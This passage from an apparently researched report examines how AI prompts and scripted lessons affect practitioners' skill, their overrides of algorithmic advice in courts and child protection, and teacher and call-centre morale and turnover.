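In another trial in the same review, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 people an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it under supervision. Here access instead raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access. The review also reports trials with 1,222 participants in total in which AI help improved immediate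 results but harmed later unassisted ones, with the harm concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

The trials had mixed results on whether AI help improves learning on average, but across them, people who took the answer tended to learn less than people who took an explanation or a hint. De Jong cites a similar finding from a study of chess players, who improved or stagnated depending on how they engaged with AI feedback. If this carries over to live prompting, a tool that gives a new tutor a finished reply is a riskier design than one that offers a hint about the child's error, though the hint takes longer to use while the child waits.

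None of these learners was working with a client live, however, and a client's presence could help or hinder learning. A tutor has less time than a programmer to study a suggestion, but sees at once whether it works on the child. The call-centre agents learned most when they followed suggestions, which would have counted as delegation in the programming trial. The agents may have learned from customers' reactions, while the programmers had to teach themselves.

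#### When to give the test

Whether skill appears to grow or fade can depend on when people are tested without assistance. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake over a month. In each session they rated some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then rated new items alone. The discussions improved their accuracy on those items by 21% on average. Their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, mostly because they got worse at spotting fakes.

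The researchers also measured unassisted accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot appeared, and found no significant change, though reports of the study tend to leave this out. Participants did worse only just after the chatbot had been judging the news for them, which looks more like the slackened attention that Budzyń and colleagues suspect than like a lost skill. An employer who tested practitioners only at the end of a prompted shift might mistake a temporary drop for deskilling. The chatbot was also built to persuade people about one item at a time, not to teach them how to judge the next.

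#### Beginners with a script

Scripted teaching ought to be a good place to look for never-skilling, since many teachers start their careers using a script. Grossman and Thompson (2008), in *Learning from Curriculum Materials*, followed three beginning English teachers and found that they kept close to their materials at first, then adapted them as they got to know their pupils and the curriculum. Valencia, Place and colleagues (2006) followed four beginning reading teachers for three years in an article subtitled *Shackles and Scaffolds*. The same kind of material could help one beginner and hinder another, depending on what the teacher already knew and what the school allowed.

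These studies describe seven people in detail, and they offer only thin evidence on whether skill grows or fades. They suggest that beginners can outgrow a script if their school lets them depart from it, which schools that enforce fidelity forbid. They don't show how teachers fare after leaving a tightly scripted school. The Bridge schools would allow a good test, because most of their teachers had no certificate when hired and some must later have taken jobs elsewhere. Researchers could compare the teachers who left with others equally new to a school without scripts.

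### Why small early differences can last

So far the evidence suggests that prompts help some people learn and leave others dependent, often within the same group. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how this could happen to people who start out almost the same.

Their model follows two quantities over time. One is skill, s, which runs from 0 to 1 and sets how well a person does alone. The other is reliance, r, the share of tasks the person hands to the AI. The AI has a fixed skill, A. In slightly simplified notation, the two change like this:

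change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − r)(1 − s) − f·r·s]

change in r = k·r(1 − r) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − A)²]

The first term in the brackets of the skill equation is learning from practice, which grows with the share of tasks people do themselves and with how much they still have to learn. The second term is fading, which grows with the share they hand over and with how much skill they have to lose, and f sets the strength of fading. The bracket in the reliance equation compares the person's errors with the AI's, so reliance rises when the person does worse than the AI and falls when the person does better. How quickly people adjust depends on k, and the factors outside the brackets keep both skill and reliance between 0 and 1.

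The equations form a feedback loop. More reliance on the AI means less practice, which lowers skill, and lower skill makes the AI look better, so reliance grows. The loop also runs the other way, since a person who practises gets better than the AI and stops needing it.

Whether skill grows or fades can depend on a small difference in how many tasks a person hands over to the AI. In an example using Huang and Vishnoi's illustrative values, the AI has skill 0.5 and f is 2. Two tutors also have skill 0.5, but one hands over 30% of tasks and the other 37%.

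The two tutors differ at the start only in the share of tasks they hand over to the AI. For the tutor who hands over 30%, learning is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and fading is 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30. Skill rises slightly, the tutor becomes better than the AI, hands over less, practises more, and ends up fully skilled and working alone. For the tutor who hands over 37%, learning is 0.315 and fading is 0.37. Skill drops slightly, the AI now looks better, and the tutor hands over more until nothing is left to practise on. The dividing line is handing over one third of tasks.

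Beginners are more at risk in this model, because the less skill people have, the less work they can hand over before they tip into dependence. A better AI lowers that limit. If the AI's skill is 0.9, even a person with skill 0.9 tips at about 5% reliance, and anyone less skilled tips at or below that level. A better AI also lengthens the period in which assisted work looks better than unassisted work would have been, so an employer who judges the tool only by assisted results would take longer to notice a problem.

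Early differences last only because of the feedback. If r never changes, everyone ends at the same skill, (1 − r) / (1 − r + f·r), wherever they started. At 30% reliance with f at 2, that is about 0.54. An employer could fix r by switching the tool off for a set share of sessions. In the model, this would stop anyone from sliding into complete dependence, but it would also stop the better tutors from reaching full skill.

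Huang and Vishnoi didn't fit their model to data, and some of its assumptions don't suit live prompting well. In the main version, people learn nothing from work they hand over, but a support agent who sends a suggested reply has at least read it, and sees what the customer says next. In another version, people learn from the AI's output. They can still become dependent, but they keep some skill. If that learning is exactly as strong as the fading, dependent people settle at half the AI's skill. In the outage analysis, though, the agents who relied on suggestions most were the ones who got faster without them, so in that job the learning may have been stronger than the fading.

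The model also assumes that people who practise enough become perfect, and so always overtake the AI eventually. This is why dependence in the model always lowers performance in the long run. If a health worker would never have matched the AI's diagnoses, dependence need not harm patients on an ordinary day, because dependent people perform exactly as well as the AI. The harm comes when the network fails or the AI is wrong. How much an employer should care depends on how often that happens and how serious the consequences are, and AI models are improving so fast that the answer will keep changing for many tasks.

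Unlike most warnings about deskilling, this one can be tested. Huang and Vishnoi suggest recording which tasks people hand over to the AI, randomly assigning some tasks they must do alone, and estimating where the dividing line falls. The skills of people on opposite sides of the line should diverge over time. The test would work particularly well for chat-based tutors and support agents, whose software already logs nearly everything.

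### Where the next good answers come from

The call-centre assistant learned from its users, so a loss of skill among the best of them could affect everyone who used it. On average, agents followed 38% of its suggestions. The most sceptical agents followed fewer than one in five in the first month, but had increased that rate by more than half by the fifth. Agents with over a year's experience started at 30%, compared with 37% for new agents, and caught up within five months.

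The top agents began following the assistant's suggestions more often, at the same pace as everyone else, although it did little for their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think they may have seen less reason to write an excellent reply when an adequate one was already on the screen. That is a sensible way for an agent to save effort, but a chat in which a top agent accepted the assistant's suggestion adds little to the assistant's next round of training.

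Agents' writing appears to have been converging. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the chats of the most and least productive agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61 after they got the assistant. Most of the change came from weaker agents, which is what the company wanted. Convergence becomes a problem only if the stronger agents also stop coming up with new answers, most obviously when the product changes and customers report a new fault. The old chats don't cover that fault, so the assistant depends on an agent working out the answer.

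No decline in the assistant appeared during the study. Agents who received later versions gained as much in their first month as those who started with earlier ones. The study covers only short- and medium-run effects at one firm with a fairly stable product, so a slow decline could still come later.

Tutor CoPilot avoids this loop because its menus came from interviews with experienced teachers, not from the chats of the tutors who use it. Its expertise can still go out of date, but only if nobody interviews more teachers. For tools that learn from their users, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest paying skilled people for the training examples they produce as well as for the customers they help. One manager told them that some contact centres already ask their best agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

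## Does a common script serve the unusual case?

Support agents sometimes get a customer whose problem appears in none of the past chats. Every kind of practitioner meets clients like this, and people disagree about how freely practitioners should depart from standard advice in such cases.

People who favour scripts and standard prompts see departures mostly as error and bias. If judges give very different sentences for the same crime, a rule that any judge can set aside won't make the sentences much more alike. Defenders of discretion think departures are the main reason to have a professional. As Lipsky argued, the public wants officials to consider individual circumstances, and nobody can list those in advance.

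### The broken-leg problem

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s, while comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. In his example, a formula predicts, usually correctly, whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given night. If it predicts a visit but you have just heard that the professor has a broken leg, you should ignore it. That doesn't make it a bad formula, because broken legs are so rare that its designers had little data on them.

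Another psychologist, Gordon Allport, made a more sweeping objection. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. The usual reply is that nobody knows all the causes at work in one person's life, so the rate among similar people is the best guide until somebody learns something specific about that person, such as a broken leg. A feeling that the client is somehow different usually isn't specific enough.

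People also see broken legs too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 review that experts who can override a formula make more wrong corrections than right ones, because they find too many exceptions. Suppose a yes-or-no prediction is right in 80% of ordinary cases and always wrong in the one case in 100 that has a broken leg. A practitioner who spots the real broken leg gains one correct answer. Reversing the prediction in an ordinary case cuts the chance of being right from 80% to 20%, an average loss of 0.6 of a correct answer. Acting on two imagined broken legs therefore loses more than spotting the real one gains, and acting on ten loses six correct answers. If the formula is right in 90% of ordinary cases, the loss is 0.8 for each imagined broken leg.

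This assumes that the practitioner's doubts are spread randomly across ordinary cases. Someone who tends to have doubts about the harder cases will lose less, and several needless departures may be justified if missing the real exception could lead to a child's death.

### Judges and risk scores

Courts have a long record of professionals departing from a machine's advice. Their tools are much simpler than live AI, giving a judge a score and a recommendation but not words to say. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, where in the early 2000s courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies on their risk of reoffending. People who scored below a cutoff were recommended for diversion, an alternative to jail or prison, but judges could reject the recommendation.

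The scores influenced judges. People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust fall in reoffending, and judges seem to have used the scores less over time.

Judges departed from the scores most systematically for young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more. Relative to older defendants, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points after the courts adopted the scores, and their sentences grew by 12%. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that these increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation.

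The formula already included age, so this was not a broken-leg case in which the judges had an extra fact. They were following a long tradition of treating the young as less to blame, and a formula that predicts reoffending doesn't measure blame. A study that measured only reoffending would count their leniency as a mistake. In the journal version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strictly following the formula would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. Whether that would be better depends on what one thinks sentencing is for.

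Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. In the courts where the scores had most influence, the gap between black and white defendants widened, partly because judges were more often lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large US criminal courts described citing scores selectively in pretrial hearings, to justify punitive conditions that eased the pressures of heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Because these judges can appear to follow the scores, counting how often they agree with them would not reveal the selective use.

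#### Bail

Bail is a cleaner test of whether people can spot exceptions, because the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city whose bail judges see an algorithm's recommendation and often override it. The paper compares each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

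Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from how similar defendants behaved after more lenient judges released them.

When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. On average, the judges' discretion raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. But the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

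The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar years of experience too, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. Their use of information that the algorithm lacked seems to have set them apart. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, but it fits Meehl's account well. Some people can spot real exceptions, but most people who think they can are mistaken.

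### Mistaken scores in child protection

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to send to an investigator. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. A screener who decides against investigating one of the highest-risk reports needs a supervisor's approval. Some of the early scores were wrong, mainly because a fault in the live database queries returned zeros instead of real data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to find out whether screeners could tell which scores were wrong.

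Screeners could tell, to a fair extent, when the software's score was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and to about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of the reports that the software flagged for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had flagged in error. The software still changed which reports they chose. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more of the high-risk ones.

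Unlike many users of live prompts, these screeners could open the county's own records, which still held the correct information, and had learned to read them before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The missing facts were also ordinary, such as a family's past contact with child protection. The study therefore shows that people can catch a data fault, which is easier than recognising a rare circumstance that no database covers.

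"Wrong" in this study also means different from the score the software should have shown, not necessarily wrong about the child. Some evidence about the children comes from the reports with scores of 11 to 15, where investigators opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15% of the others. But investigators probably read the same records as the screeners, so the two judgments aren't fully independent.

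Workers also respond differently to the same score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that, at a given score, senior workers on a child abuse hotline were far more likely than junior ones to send a report for investigation. The senior workers could be more cautious or have better judgment, and determining which would require knowing what later happened to the children.

#### Newer trials

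Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, linked child protection records to hospital records in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of reports, they could consult a score predicting whether the child would enter foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it. The trial had a sample of 4,681. Children whose reports came with a score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated the same share of reports as before.

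The teams achieved this without following the scores, since they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Their written notes suggest that they spent more time on things the score did not include, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since earlier reports. The gains were concentrated in complicated reports, including those where the workers said they were unsure. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the software would have done alone. They had to estimate this because law and practice ruled out a trial in which software made the decisions.

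A tool can therefore help people with unusual cases by taking over the routine part of the work. This one condensed a family's history into one number, so the workers could think about the current report. The result is weaker evidence for tools that suggest what to say next, because those tools replace some of the thinking that the score left to the workers.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) gives a less flattering picture, based on transcripts of similar meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Across 207 reports, only some of which came with a score, the researchers found two decisions that workers changed because of a high score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that it relied too much on the past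 and lacked context.

The complaint that a score misses the context is true of every score, so it can't show which scores to reject. Workers who wrongly rejected a score would also seldom have found out. About 35% of children with the top score of 20 entered out-of-home care within two years. A worker who dismissed every such score as missing the context would therefore have seemed right about two times in three, even if the context had no effect on the outcome.

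### Strict and adapted teaching

Schools seldom record when teachers depart from a script and what happens next, but Quinn and Kim (2017), in *Scaffolding fidelity and adaptation in educational program implementation*, tested adaptation of a reading programme by randomly assigning teachers to two groups. One group had to teach the programme as written, while the other could make structured adaptations, which are changes that teachers choose within limits set by the programme's designers.

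Teachers new to the programme learned more and improved their classroom practice more when they followed it strictly, while structured adaptation worked better for teachers who already knew it. Pupils gained more from the adapted version only if their teacher had taught the strict version before.

Experience here means experience with this programme, so someone who has taught for twenty years could still count as new. The result supports a sequence for anyone starting on a new method more than it supports scripts for young teachers. A likely reason is that people can't tell which parts of a method matter until they have seen it work. Education researchers call a change that destroys what made a programme effective a "lethal mutation", and someone who has never taught the original can't recognise one.

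A later trial found a small advantage for adaptation. In *Asset-Based Implementation of Structured Adaptations in an Online Third-Grade Content Literacy Intervention* (Relyea, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), 95 teachers taught a reading programme over Zoom during the pandemic to 1,914 pupils in 26 schools. Teachers in the adapting group could change the pace, the support they gave and how pupils worked together. Their pupils scored 0.07 standard deviations higher on science reading and 0.09 higher on background knowledge, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd or 54th. An earlier trial of teachers adapting a summer reading programme found a gain of 0.12 standard deviations in reading comprehension.

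The adapting teachers also worked in teams on how to engage their pupils, so some of the gain may have come from the teamwork. All the teachers taught the same programme, so the trial compares two ways of using a common plan and can't show what teachers would achieve without one. Its results don't contradict Direct Instruction's large gains, which came with fixed wording.

Relyea and colleagues also point out that teachers adapt programmes whether or not they are allowed to. Reading First, a US initiative that accompanied the No Child Left Behind Act, required schools to follow prescribed reading methods faithfully, but evaluators still found wide differences between classrooms. Some coaches helped teachers work the principles into their own lessons, while others enforced compliance. A ban on adaptation may therefore mostly affect whether teachers admit to adapting and whether anyone helps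 them do it well.

### When the lesson has already failed

A pupil who doesn't understand a scripted lesson is a kind of broken-leg case. The script rested on a prediction that its explanation would work for most children, and the teacher now has evidence that it didn't work for this one. In the Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth ISD’s new guidelines ask teachers to work from rigid scripts*, from November 2025, teachers describe how the Texas district handles such pupils. Each lesson has slides, a detailed script and a short quiz, and pupils who fail the quiz get a second scripted lesson. A high school English teacher told the paper that the second script is often worded almost identically to the first, which leaves no room to explain the material another way.

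Hearing something twice can help a child who was distracted the first time but is unlikely to help one who listened and misunderstood, and teachers can't tell the two apart from a quiz score alone. The same teacher said that some quizzes tested material the lesson hadn't covered or used misleading wording, in which case the quiz was at fault.

This account comes from one teacher, whom the paper didn't name, and the district has a reasonable case. Elementary teachers there get one planning period a day, and even this critic described the previous curriculum as "just thoughts and prayers". The timetable includes 20 minutes for extra help in each teaching block. Rosa Rojas, a fifth-grade maths and science teacher then in her twelfth year in the district, uses the scripts as suggestions. She meets colleagues beforehand to work out what might confuse pupils, then takes those who are stuck aside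 and explains it differently. That is close to structured adaptation. She spoke alongside two district officials, but if her account is accurate, teachers in one district are using the same kind of material with very different amounts of discretion.

### Does live AI remove the objection?

Live AI addresses the Fort Worth complaint well because its designers don't have to foresee each mistake. A language model can read the child's wrong answer and offer a different explanation from the one that failed, as Tutor CoPilot does when a tutor asks for another suggestion.

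Language models also change Meehl's problem. A formula can't use a fact that its designers left out, so the person using it has to notice the professor's broken leg and overrule the prediction. If someone tells a language model about the leg, it will predict that he stays home, so noticing the exception and typing it in may be enough.

However, a model can take account of everything in its input and still favour what usually works. The Learning Professional's article on AI coaching gives an example from work by the education researcher Heather Hill, one of its authors. Hill asked ChatGPT 5.1 for feedback on transcripts of three maths lessons that experts had rated as low, medium and high in quality. ChatGPT reviewed the lessons afterwards, but a live AI coach would have to make the same judgments faster.

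ChatGPT's analysis of the poor lesson closely matched the experts'. For example, it identified that students only had to work out how many pizzas a class would need in a task meant to teach pie charts. Its analysis of the middling lesson mostly matched theirs too, but it recommended a rule about moving the decimal point for converting percentages to decimals, while the experts preferred an explanation of why the two forms express the same value.

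ChatGPT did worst on the best lesson, in which the teacher asked pupils to choose suitable graphs for several small sets of data. Some of the tasks had more than one correct answer, but ChatGPT marked the teacher down for accepting several. It also criticised the lesson for drifting, apparently because of rich discussions between pairs of pupils. It recommended "concise, step-by-step directions", which would have made the task less demanding. When Hill had it use the experts' rating instrument, its advice came closer to theirs, but it rated the lesson too low and still treated the different correct methods as a source of confusion.

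Three transcripts are a small test, and newer models may do better. But one would expect this pattern from advice based on the typical lesson. Clear steps would improve most muddled lessons, so a coach who always recommended them would usually be right. The unusual case here was a teacher doing something harder and better, and a less confident teacher might have taken the advice. Common advice can also make the best practitioners more average, which is a different worry from the usual one about struggling pupils.

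#### What the software doesn't receive

Much of what teachers learn through professional noticing, as they watch a pupil work and choose the next question, does not appear in a transcript. A child who gets 7 by counting on their fingers and a child who remembers the answer both type "7", but they need different next questions.

Researchers are only starting to test whether AI can judge noticing. Narang's *Can AI Tell How Well Teachers Notice?* (November 2026) describes a project by Molly Fisher and colleagues in which about 150 practising and trainee teachers will complete noticing exercises, two of them built around classroom videos. Experts and commercial AI tools, including Claude and ChatGPT, will score the teachers' responses, and the researchers will compare the scores. The tools won't receive any video of pupils. Data collection with teachers starts in spring 2027, and Fisher hopes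 eventually to send feedback within 24 hours, which current technology doesn't allow. She acknowledges the objection that software will miss feelings and body language. Even if the project succeeds, it will show only that AI can assess a teacher's account of what a child did, whereas a live prompt would need to work from the child.

Some of the gaps are practical and may close. The Learning Professional found that classroom microphones often miss what pupils say, and better microphones would help. Video could let software follow a child counting on their fingers. The mood of a room is harder to detect, because a teacher judges it partly by knowing what the class is normally like.

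Child-protection scores draw on years of records but include nothing about today's phone call. Tutor CoPilot has the opposite gap. It receives only the recent chat, so it can't take into account that the child cried over fractions last week. The software's owner mostly decides how much of a pupil's history to supply. A company could provide every past session, at some loss of privacy for the child, but the software would still lack what a teacher learns in the corridor.

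Teachers who use AI to prepare lessons keep having to supply this kind of knowledge. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* (December 2026) describes seven middle school maths teachers who used ChatGPT to fit word problems to their pupils' interests. A problem about a particular video game worked, but one about video games in general didn't, and the teachers had to correct ChatGPT's guesses about what their pupils liked. Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University, who led the study, said that adapting the results hadn't become any less work in three years, even with training. Those teachers could make corrections at their desks, but a tutor with a child waiting has no time to explain to the software what it got wrong, and will either send the suggestion or quietly write something else.

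If tutors write something else, the employer learns only that they overrode the prompt. Letting them give a reason in one click, such as "this pupil has tried that already", would help the company separate real exceptions from imagined ones. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits everyone, because the best judges should keep their freedom while most might do better by following the algorithm. An employer could likewise give more latitude to practitioners whose departures turn out well. But that takes many recorded decisions per person and a clear measure of success, and a tutoring company with one short quiz per lesson would struggle to tell skill from luck.

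## What does prompting do to morale, workload and turnover?

Practitioners react very differently to being told what to say. In English schools, teachers who use ready-made lessons report less control over their work. In Houston, teachers left in large numbers after the district imposed such lessons on many of its schools. But call-centre agents with live AI suggestions became less likely to quit. Part of the reason may be that some practitioners can ignore prompts more easily than others. A tutor who dislikes a suggested reply can write something else, whereas a teacher who has to reach a particular slide by a particular minute can't, at least while somebody is watching.

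### Less say and no lighter workload

The fullest account from teachers is Traianou, Stevenson and colleagues' *Are you on slide 8 yet?*, the study of standardised curricula that Yarker discusses. The National Education Union commissioned it and published it in April 2025. The researchers surveyed 1,655 union members online in February 2024, all of them teachers or middle leaders in English schools. They also interviewed 40 members, 19 of them in focus groups recruited from delegates to the union's conference.

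They defined standardised curricula as schemes of work, programmes or packages that are ready for teachers to follow. This includes commercial phonics programmes and slides that a school writes for itself, whether the school expects teachers to use every slide or lets them pick out the useful parts. By this definition, 90% of primary teachers and 54% of secondary teachers had followed a standardised curriculum in the past year.

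Secondary teachers who had done so gave lower scores for their control over teaching and for their own ability:

| Average score out of 10, secondary teachers | No standardised curriculum | Standardised curriculum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control over planning and teaching | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Confidence in teaching well | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Confidence in engaging pupils | 7.0 | 6.4 |

Primary teachers who followed a standardised curriculum also reported less control than those who didn't (4.9 against 5.3), but they were about as confident. The report's summary states that teachers who don't use these curricula are more confident, which is true only of secondary teachers. The comparison among primary teachers is also weak, because only 80 of the 763 didn't use a standardised curriculum.

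The result on control is partly true by definition, because teachers have less control over a lesson that somebody else wrote. The gap was widest on the content of courses and lessons. The gap in confidence is more worrying, but a one-time survey can't show that the packages caused it. A school may buy a package because many of its teachers are already unsure of the subject. Controlling school leaders may impose packages and also restrict teachers in other ways.

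Teachers had very negative views of their workload, at about 2 out of 10 or lower, and those who followed a standardised curriculum did not differ significantly from those who did not. Yet 40% of users mentioned workload when asked to name advantages of these curricula. Traianou and colleagues suggest that the packages replace one task with another, because teachers who no longer plan lessons have to adapt them. One teacher in a focus group said that changing the materials probably took as long as making them.

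Alternatively, the questions may have been too blunt to detect a modest time saving. The workload score came from three statements, such as "I have an acceptable workload". Full-time teachers in England averaged 52.4 hours a week in 2023, according to government figures that the report cites. A teacher who saved two of those hours could still disagree strongly with all three statements.

Working fewer hours may not feel like much relief if teachers have less choice in how they work. The report cites research by Francis Green on "work strain", which combines intense work with little say over how to do it. The share of British teachers under high strain rose from almost none in 1992 to 27.3% in 2017. It had already reached 21.3% in 2012, before the curriculum changes that the report links to the recent spread of packages, so packages can't be the main cause of the long-term rise.

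Daniel Kebede, general secretary of the National Education Union, said in the *NEU report on the impact of standardised curricula on teachers* that the packages were giving teachers less say and that reduced autonomy leads teachers to leave. The survey doesn't show that reduced autonomy leads teachers to leave, because it measured autonomy, confidence and workload only once and didn't track who left. The sample matched the national workforce on characteristics such as gender and region, but it contained only union members, and those who resented their school's slides may have been more likely to reply.

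### Who welcomes a script

American teachers with scripts also report less autonomy. In *Autonomy in the spaces* (2024), Narayanan, Shields and Delhagen surveyed 155 teachers in district schools and in charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Teachers who wrote their own lessons and high school teachers felt the most autonomy, while those who received scripted plans and elementary teachers felt the least, so the pupils' age may explain some of the difference.

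Interviews with 17 teachers showed that schools with similar rules could produce very different experiences, depending on whether teachers and managers trusted each other. Without trust, planning could feel restrictive or isolating. This fits what happened in Fort Worth, where Rosa Rojas treats her district's scripts as suggestions, while a colleague elsewhere in the district finds them rigid.

Some teachers welcome the help. Korbey (2025), in *Why US schools have fallen in love with scripted lessons*, quotes Abby Boruff, a second-grade teacher in Des Moines, who says that having a curriculum means she no longer works 65 or 70 hours a week. Korbey also cites a survey that found American teachers spent an average of 12 hours a week building lessons outside working hours. In England, several primary teachers told Traianou and colleagues that they wanted packages for subjects they didn't know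 well, and one pointed out that she was neither a historian nor a geographer.

New teachers should have the most to gain, but most of the people who say so in these accounts aren't new teachers. In Frederick County, Maryland, new teachers go over the scripts with principals and coaches before lessons, and the county's school leaders credit this preparation, along with coaching and training, with improving test scores. One English teacher with seven colleagues teaching physics, not all of them specialists, liked having a lesson that anybody could deliver competently. Beginners may well agree, since Grossman and Thompson's new English teachers kept close to their materials at first. But a manager being relieved that a lesson will be adequate doesn't show that the beginner teaching it is happy.

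### Houston's timed lessons

Texas took over Houston's school district in June 2023, replaced the elected board and appointed Mike Miles as superintendent. Miles introduced the New Education System, which gives teachers scripted lesson plans and regular coaching. It began in 85 schools, 28 that had no choice and 57 that opted in, and covered 130 by the next year. Korbey describes lessons with activities timed in seconds, such as 10 seconds to log on to a laptop and 30 seconds to talk to a partner.

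The 130 schools must use the district's curriculum, with slides, timed activities and quizzes, according to the Houston Defender. Caroline Ship, a retired English teacher with 38 years' experience, told the paper that teachers had to correct many errors in the English materials before their lessons. Miles disagreed, but said the district had corrected errors and was still improving the materials.

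The best turnover figures come from *Houston ISD Takeover* (Templeton, Friedman and Heller, 2026), which used state records to follow each year's teachers into the next school year.

| Where Houston's teachers were a year later | Average, 2016–17 to 2022–23 | Teachers in 2022–23 | Teachers in 2023–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching at the same school | 74.8% | 71.5% | 58.6% |
| Teaching at another Houston school | 6.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
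| Teaching in another Texas district or charter school | 7.7% | 6.9% | 12.4% |
| In a non-teaching job in public schools | 5.9% | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Gone from Texas public schools | 5.5% | 6.2% | 12.0% |

About 32% of the teachers in 2023–24 were no longer teaching in Houston a year later, compared with about 20% of the previous year's teachers. Departures were close to normal in the summer of 2023, when Miles arrived, and surged only after teachers had worked under the new management for a year.

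Houston also hired many more people without a teaching certificate, who may be more likely to leave. Their number rose from 106 to 1,096 in the first year. But even if all of them had left, about 25% of the other teachers would still have left, well above 20%. By 2024–25 nearly a fifth of Houston's teachers had no certificate, and the number with standard certificates had fallen by more than 2,200 since the takeover.

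It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the scripts. Houston also began tying salaries to performance ratings and assignments, and a state takeover is unsettling in itself. Templeton and colleagues don't report departures separately for schools with and without the scripted model, but their staffing figures provide limited evidence. In the second year the number of teachers fell by 16% in the original 85 schools and by only 2% in the schools with more autonomy. But the original 85 had added more than 800 teachers the year before, so part of the fall may be the district undoing its own hiring.

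Turnover also rose across Texas, from 14.3% in 2020–21 to 21.4% in 2022–23, according to the Legislative Budget Board's *Teacher Retention*. But Good Reason Houston reports that four districts in the area were back at or below their 2019 turnover rates by 2023–24, while Houston's rate was 12 percentage points higher than in 2019. It attributes a significant part of the increase to the state's intervention.

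Miles replies that Houston is keeping the right people. According to district figures for 2024–25 in Community Impact's *Houston ISD Superintendent Mike Miles touts retention rate among high performing teachers* (2025), Houston kept 89% of its top-rated teachers, 20% of its lowest-rated and about 77% overall. If the ratings are sound, some of the turnover helped pupils. But the ratings are the district's own, and the number of teachers with 16 or more years of experience fell by 16% in the second year of the takeover.

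Fort Worth, also under state control, may be heading the same way. KERA News' *Record teacher turnover leaves FWISD with few vacancies — but fewer veteran educators* (2026) reports that 1,102 of the district's teachers resigned or retired in 2025–26, 279 of them veterans. Statewide attrition fell to 12% that year, the lowest rate since 2021–22, according to EdTrust's *What to Know from Texas' Latest Teacher Workforce Data*, so a general rise in departures doesn't explain Fort Worth's record. At a job fair, an incoming principal told candidates that he would coach them and that they wouldn't have to work out the new lessons alone. That might appeal to beginners, and the district now needs more of them. Rettig worried about this cycle, in which scripts drive out experienced teachers and schools then need scripts for their replacements.

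### Agents who stayed

In call centres, however, agents with an AI assistant were less likely to leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared them with agents of equal experience who didn't have the assistant. Among agents with less than six months in the job, about 25% of those without the assistant left, and the rate was about 10 percentage points lower for those with it. Departures also fell at every skill level.

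The researchers advise more caution about the turnover result than about their main ones. They could compare an agent's speed before and after the agent got the assistant, but an agent quits only once, so for turnover they had to compare different agents. If managers gave the assistant first to agents they expected to stay, it would appear to reduce turnover more than it did.

The evidence on customers' behaviour is stronger, and it suggests a reason for agents to stay. Support agents put up with a good deal of abuse, including swearing and messages typed in capitals. The researchers used a language model to score the tone of messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Customers' messages averaged 0.14, and the assistant raised this by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Customers had asked for a manager in about 6% of chats, and these requests fell by almost a quarter.

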